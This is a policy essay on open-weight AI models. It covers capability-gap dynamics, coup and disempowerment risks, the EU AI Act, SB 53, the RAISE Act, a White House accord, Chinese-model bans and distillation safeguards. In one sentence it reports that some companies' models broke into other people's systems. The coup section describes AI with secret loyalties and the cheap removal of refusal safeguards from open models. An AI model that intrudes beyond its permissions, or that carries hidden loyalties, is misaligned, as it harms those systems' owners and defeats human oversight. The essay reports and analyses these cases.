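The larger group can also make the next model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training. The smaller group has to wait for a company to release new weights, and the company may decide not to. Alibaba is one of the best-known makers of open models, but Epoch lists the large Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's servers. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for about two weeks before it released the weights, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*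 (2026) reported on 5 November.

Open developers may depend on closed ones too. In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, according to the AI newsletter *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, which also mentions experts' doubts about the claim. If open labs rely heavily on distillation, they can stay close behind the leaders but will struggle to pass them, and a closed lab could slow them down by withholding its best model. Zuckerberg defends distillation, and Techdirt quotes his view that restricting foreign open models would centralize AI.

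### A steady delay can hide a growing lead

Whether a delay of a few months matters depends on how AI improves. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the ratio between leader and follower increases only if growth is faster than exponential.

Let *x* be a lab's capability. In exponential growth, a lab improves in proportion to what it already has:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*, which gives *x*(*t*) = *x*₀*e*^*t*

If one lab starts at 1.1 and another at 1, both multiply by the same amount, and the leader is always 10 per cent ahead. Now suppose that better AI also speeds up the research, so that the growth *rate* rises with capability:

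d*x*/d*t* = *x*², which gives *x*(*t*) = 1/(1/*x*₀ − *t*)

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader divided by follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

At *t* = 0.9, the leader's capability is 1/(0.909 − 0.9), or about 110, and the follower's is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Soon afterwards the formula gives the leader infinite capability, which is impossible. A shortage of chips, electricity or experiments would slow the leader before then, so the equation can describe only part of the process.

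The follower always reaches a given level about 0.09 units of time after the leader, whether the level is 2 or 10. If that delay is three months, the whole table covers about 30 months. The gap measured in months would stay at three throughout, while the leader's advantage grew from 10 per cent to elevenfold.

Epoch's figures are therefore weaker evidence for a balance of power than they look. The gap has stayed at three or four months since 2023, which is consistent with open labs keeping up but also with their being about to fall behind. Epoch's measure of the gap in index points, which averaged 8 in early 2026, is more direct, but nobody knows how much difference in power a point represents.

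Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies a lab's compute by 100. The first lab to make one can use it to find further leaps before anyone else does, and he doubts that labs would stay close to each other in such a race. An open release can close the gap at once, since everyone who downloads the weights has the same model as the developer. But this works only if the lab that made the leap publishes its model, and that lab has the most to lose by doing so. Buterin's proposals to force technology to spread are meant to address this problem.

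### Coups, and losing influence without one

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI can do their jobs, their refusal would no longer stop a coup. The report identifies three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of the law, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful AI capabilities. To prevent exclusive access, it recommends sharing those capabilities with several independent parties.

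Open weights help most against exclusive access. If an opposition party, a newspaper and a court all have a model nearly as good as the president's, they are more likely to notice a plot, and no company can cut them off. Open weights may also help a little against secret loyalties, because more researchers can examine a published model, though all of them could miss a well-hidden loyalty. But open weights make it easier to create an overtly loyal model. A general could train an open model to stop refusing illegal orders, just as other users remove its refusals to help with hacking.

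Davidson and his colleagues' recommendation also stops short of publishing models. A developer could give the same model to the legislature, the courts and the auditors without giving it to criminals. With enough compute, these institutions would be no weaker against the president than if everyone had the model. But someone has to choose the recipients, and a government planning a coup would try to choose them itself.

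*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could gradually lose power without a coup or a single ruler. Economies, governments and culture serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies could neglect its citizens' schools and health, much as some oil states do. People would then have less influence to demand better.

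Spreading AI among many firms may not protect workers' power, which is a serious problem for decentralists. Suppose a hundred competing firms each have their own open model. If AI does the work at a tenth of the cost, each firm has to replace its staff or lose customers to one that has. Power may be evenly balanced among the firms while their workers lose most of theirs. Cheap open models could speed this up by letting small firms automate as readily as large ones. Zuckerberg could answer that people would earn a living through their own agents. That may be true, but their income would depend on how much compute and capital they had, which open models don't provide.

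Supporters of open weights have a good case for the more modest claim that open models spread the power to decide what a model may do, which otherwise belongs to its developer. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, another issue of the same newsletter, a 2026 industry letter also argues that closed models create concentrated points of failure. One bad decision at a closed lab affects all its customers on the same day.

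This argument is strong because it doesn't need the two sides to be equal. A newspaper running ten copies of an open model can't match a government running ten million, but it can keep working after the government has told every AI company to drop it as a customer. The letter's signatories, whom the newsletter describes as "Big Tech", also asked governments to widen start-ups' access to compute and invest in shared training infrastructure. So even industry supporters of open weights recognize that publishing them isn't enough.

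### What open release decentralizes

Open release advances one of the four senses of decentralization, the number of developers, more than the other three. Thousands of teams can now modify a strong model, and a team in Singapore modified one of Alibaba's without needing permission for each change. Far fewer teams can train such a model from scratch, so most still depend on a handful of companies to publish the next one.

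Open models add fewer users than their supporters often suggest, because closed services already reach so many people. OpenAI alone serves about a billion. Open models most help users whom closed services exclude, overcharge or can't be trusted to protect, such as a hospital with confidential records or a country under sanctions.

Releasing open models has not spread ownership of compute. It may even increase demand for the largest owners' machines, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to open models as well as closed ones.

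Releasing a model's weights has a real but small effect on political authority. A government can still regulate chips, cloud companies and anyone it can find, but it can't erase every copy of a published model. Buterin, replying to Alexander, warns of a small group in one country deciding who will be a second-class citizen of the new world. A country that already has the weights can keep that version if the US or Chinese government cuts it off, but it still needs computers to run it and can't make either government allow the release of a better one.

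## The rules that governments and companies now set for open models

By the end of 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws about the most capable AI models, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The laws and the accord require tests, documents and reports, but developers can still decide to publish a model's weights without asking permission.

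| Instrument | Who is covered | Before release | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; above the line, also safety tests and risk reduction | Incident reports above the line, demands to withdraw the model, and fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
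| California's SB 53 | Developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework and a report on the model | Incident reports within 15 days, and fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
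| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, with people inside and outside the company to check them | Nothing that a court can enforce |

### What the laws ask of an open-weight developer

The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and instructions for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

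A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the European limit after about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. On that much text, K3.1 Pro would have needed about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the European limit but less than a quarter of the Californian one. California also counts later training, which could bring the total closer to its limit, but K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in the world, may well fall outside SB 53.

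The exemption also depends on the licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence is not open source if it restricts commercial use or requires very large users to ask for permission. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence qualifies for the exemption, but the "limited commercial terms" of Meta's Muse Spark Open probably don't.

SB 53 mostly holds large developers to commitments they write themselves. Each must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, follow it, and tell the truth about it. The law counts letting outsiders copy or modify a model as deploying it, so releasing weights requires the same report as launching a new chatbot. But a company with an undemanding framework can publish a risky model without breaking the law. New York's legislature went further in 2025, passing a bill that would have forbidden any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm,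 but the final version dropped the ban.

New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but if the company had published the model's weights months earlier, the finding would help only with the next model.

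Incident reporting rules have a similar weakness. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. The developer of a closed model can look through its logs, but a developer of open weights may learn about an attack from the news, or never learn that its model was involved.

The European Commission has the strongest power over published models. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand that developers restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine developers that refuse. Withdrawing a model would remove the official download but not the copies on other people's machines.

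The EU's rules also don't reach most people who alter a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party estimate that removing safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour for one of Nvidia's B300 chips, $5,000 buys about 700 hours. If the chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, that is 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. The threshold for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is more than a thousand times higher. The person who removes the safeguards therefore has none of the developer's duties to test the altered model or report on it, though they could still break a criminal law by using it.

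### The White House accord

President Trump, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI of every kind, because it is Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor also checks it, and a committee of independent directors receives all the reports. Companies must also make sure their models don't break into other people's systems, as models from three of the signatories had recently done.

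Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

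The government also tests models before release under an executive order of 2 June. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, writes that companies may submit a model up to 30 days before public release, somewhat later than under Meta's proposal to share unfinished checkpoints. Such a test matters more for open weights than for a closed model, because no one can fix a problem in every copy of open weights after release. But Moonshot has little reason to submit a model to the US government. The terms that companies had agreed to were also confidential. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked Trump in September to make them public.

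### Whether to ban Chinese models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted the White House to take up the question of open weights in July 2026. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report, describes officials considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings, rather than an outright ban, to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. A few days later, a White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned Nvidia chips and on the outputs of American models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

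The Commerce Department had considered a tougher measure the year before, adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* says this would effectively have cut Americans off from the labs' technology unless they had a licence. That seems doubtful for open weights, because the list mainly controls what Americans may supply to a company, not files that the company gives away. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, is already on the list, yet the House Homeland Security Committee found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy. The committee also reports that a US government institute rated Zhipu's newest model the most capable open model yet at cyberattacks.

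On 24 July Jensen Huang used his first post on X to oppose a possible ban (Fortune, 2026). He shared *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft had organized. The letter began with 25 signatories, and Park (2026) pointed out in *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn’t Show* that OpenAI and Anthropic were missing. OpenAI soon joined. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organizations as signatories, including Google, Meta and Amazon but not Anthropic.

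The letter argues that open weights let an organization choose a model that suits the job, keep control of its data and avoid dependence on one supplier. It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It responds that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that many teams examining an open model will find more of its flaws. The incident at Hugging Face supports the claim about defenders.

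The letter is weaker on models that might be too dangerous to release. It warns against "premature restrictions" and calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for most software, because people can repair the damage and tighten the law, but in biology the first demonstrated harm could be an epidemic. Many of the signatories also benefit commercially from open models, because they sell chips, rent out servers or would otherwise have to pay for closed models. This is no reason to reject the argument, but it makes the number of signatories less impressive.

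Three days later, Anthropic published its position, stating that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (quoted in Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Amodei warned instead about authoritarian governments getting more powerful AI than the United States and about misuse in cyberattacks and biology. He also asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler 2026) likewise rejects both a ban and ignoring the risks.

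The administration did not ban Chinese open-weight models. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), it had also not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List for distillation by 15 October. Two narrower proposals were before Congress. A House bill, H.R. 10670, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models and any software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would place much the same restrictions on the Department of Defense, covering models from ten named developers and "derivative" models made from them by fine-tuning, merging or distillation.

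Derivatives are hard to find. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove from American networks, but notes that a model, unlike a radio on a tower, can be renamed and built into other products without anyone disclosing its origin. Purchasing rules partly solve this problem, because the government can make each seller state what its product contains and punish those that lie, rather than find every copy itself. These rules don't reach a private company that downloads a model for its own use, because no sale to the government takes place.

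### Distillation and overseas computing

Two other kinds of restriction took effect that autumn, and both acted on the next model rather than on weights that were already public.

AI companies have imposed one of these rules, safeguards against distillation, without waiting for a law. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped customers from editing conversation records, a method some had used to extract the model's reasoning. It also began to detect bulk extraction, cut suspects' quotas and charge them for some requests that returned nothing useful. Anthropic said these measures had reduced the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. A lab would therefore have to make 10 to 100 times as many requests to extract the same amount.

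The other restriction is a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres outside China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because of the safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

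Suppose an open lab is three months behind the leaders when it publishes a major model, and the leaders improve steadily. With six months between releases, the lab falls nine months behind before the next one and averages six. With a year between releases, it falls 15 months behind and averages nine. The real effect could be smaller, because other labs may publish in between and Z.ai has already released a smaller model, GLM-5.4. Z.ai says the model's new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

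These measures give governments and defenders more time before a dangerous capability becomes public. They also let a company decide how far behind to keep its competitors. The letter of 24 July defends distillation as a normal technique and objects only to "unlawful" extraction. But no American law deals specifically with distillation, so much depends on the terms of use that each closed lab writes. Zhou reports that the White House adviser David Sacks suggested such private defences could reduce the need for the government to step in. Customers would then have no public body to appeal to. Anthropic puts its rate of false alarms below 0.1 per cent. If that rate applies to customers, up to 1,000 in every million could still be wrongly flagged.

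### Limits that the labs would set themselves

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more ambitious private rule on 30 November. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

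The limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also published the scores of its own base models over time. These models have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants or agents.

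Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work together. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. The last point is a serious problem for a limit based on perplexity, because a lab that had reached the limit could leave its base model unchanged and make the finished agent much more capable by other means.

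Even honest labs would need care to compare their models, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total error of 400 in natural-log units, but one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250. Their perplexities per token are *e*² and *e*^1.6, or 7.4 and 5.0. For a fair comparison, the labs would have to use the same secret text and score it per character. The measure works best on open-weight models whose makers haven't agreed to anything, because anyone can run them and check, but only after the weights are public.

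An agreement among a few American companies wouldn't bind Moonshot or any other developer that stayed out. If the leaders stopped at a limit and an outsider was three months behind, the outsider would reach the limit in three months at the leaders' old pace, or in six at half that pace. It could then pass them and publish the result, so the agreement would delay progress beyond the limit only until the outsider caught up.

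The members would have some influence over the outsider, since they could refuse to let it distil their models. If it depended on distillation, their pause would slow it down too. Google could refuse to rent it computers, though Chinese cloud companies might still rent to it. Buterin's soft pause avoids the problem of outsiders by stopping everyone's industrial hardware at once, but it needs governments, as would any limit that had to cover every developer. The companies have another reason to involve the state, because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product could break American competition law. Amodei has already moved in that direction, following an earlier essay on pacing the frontier with five things that AI legislation should include, according to Mowshowitz.

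### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Decentralists object that rules like these favour the companies that are already ahead. A safety team, an outside audit and lawyers cost roughly the same for any developer of a frontier model. If they cost $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. Fines can also weigh more on smaller companies. SB 53's $1 million fine would be a nuisance to the smaller company but negligible to the larger one, whereas the EU's fines grow with turnover because they are set as a percentage of it.

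The usual reply is that the laws exempt small developers, and this is a sufficient answer for most people who build on open models. A university that adapts Qwen to a local language has no obligations under the California, New York or Illinois laws. Even a start-up that trained a model above California's compute threshold would be exempt from most of SB 53 until its revenue passed $500 million.

The six signatories of the accord agreed to meet regularly to set best practices for AI safety, and Mascellino reports that the text allows for its measures to become law eventually. A small open-weight developer may have no obligations today but later be bound by rules that its largest competitors drafted. Companies that sell synthetic DNA face less of this problem, because a public body writes the standard for screening their orders.

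The thresholds also become harder to defend as AI improves. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a lab that gives its best model away may earn very little. Compute is a better guide at any one time, but developers need less of it each year to reach the same ability. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 will take fewer than 10²⁵ a little over two years later, which would put a model with that ability below even the European threshold. Regulators could lower the thresholds to keep up, but they would then cover the small developers they are meant to exempt.
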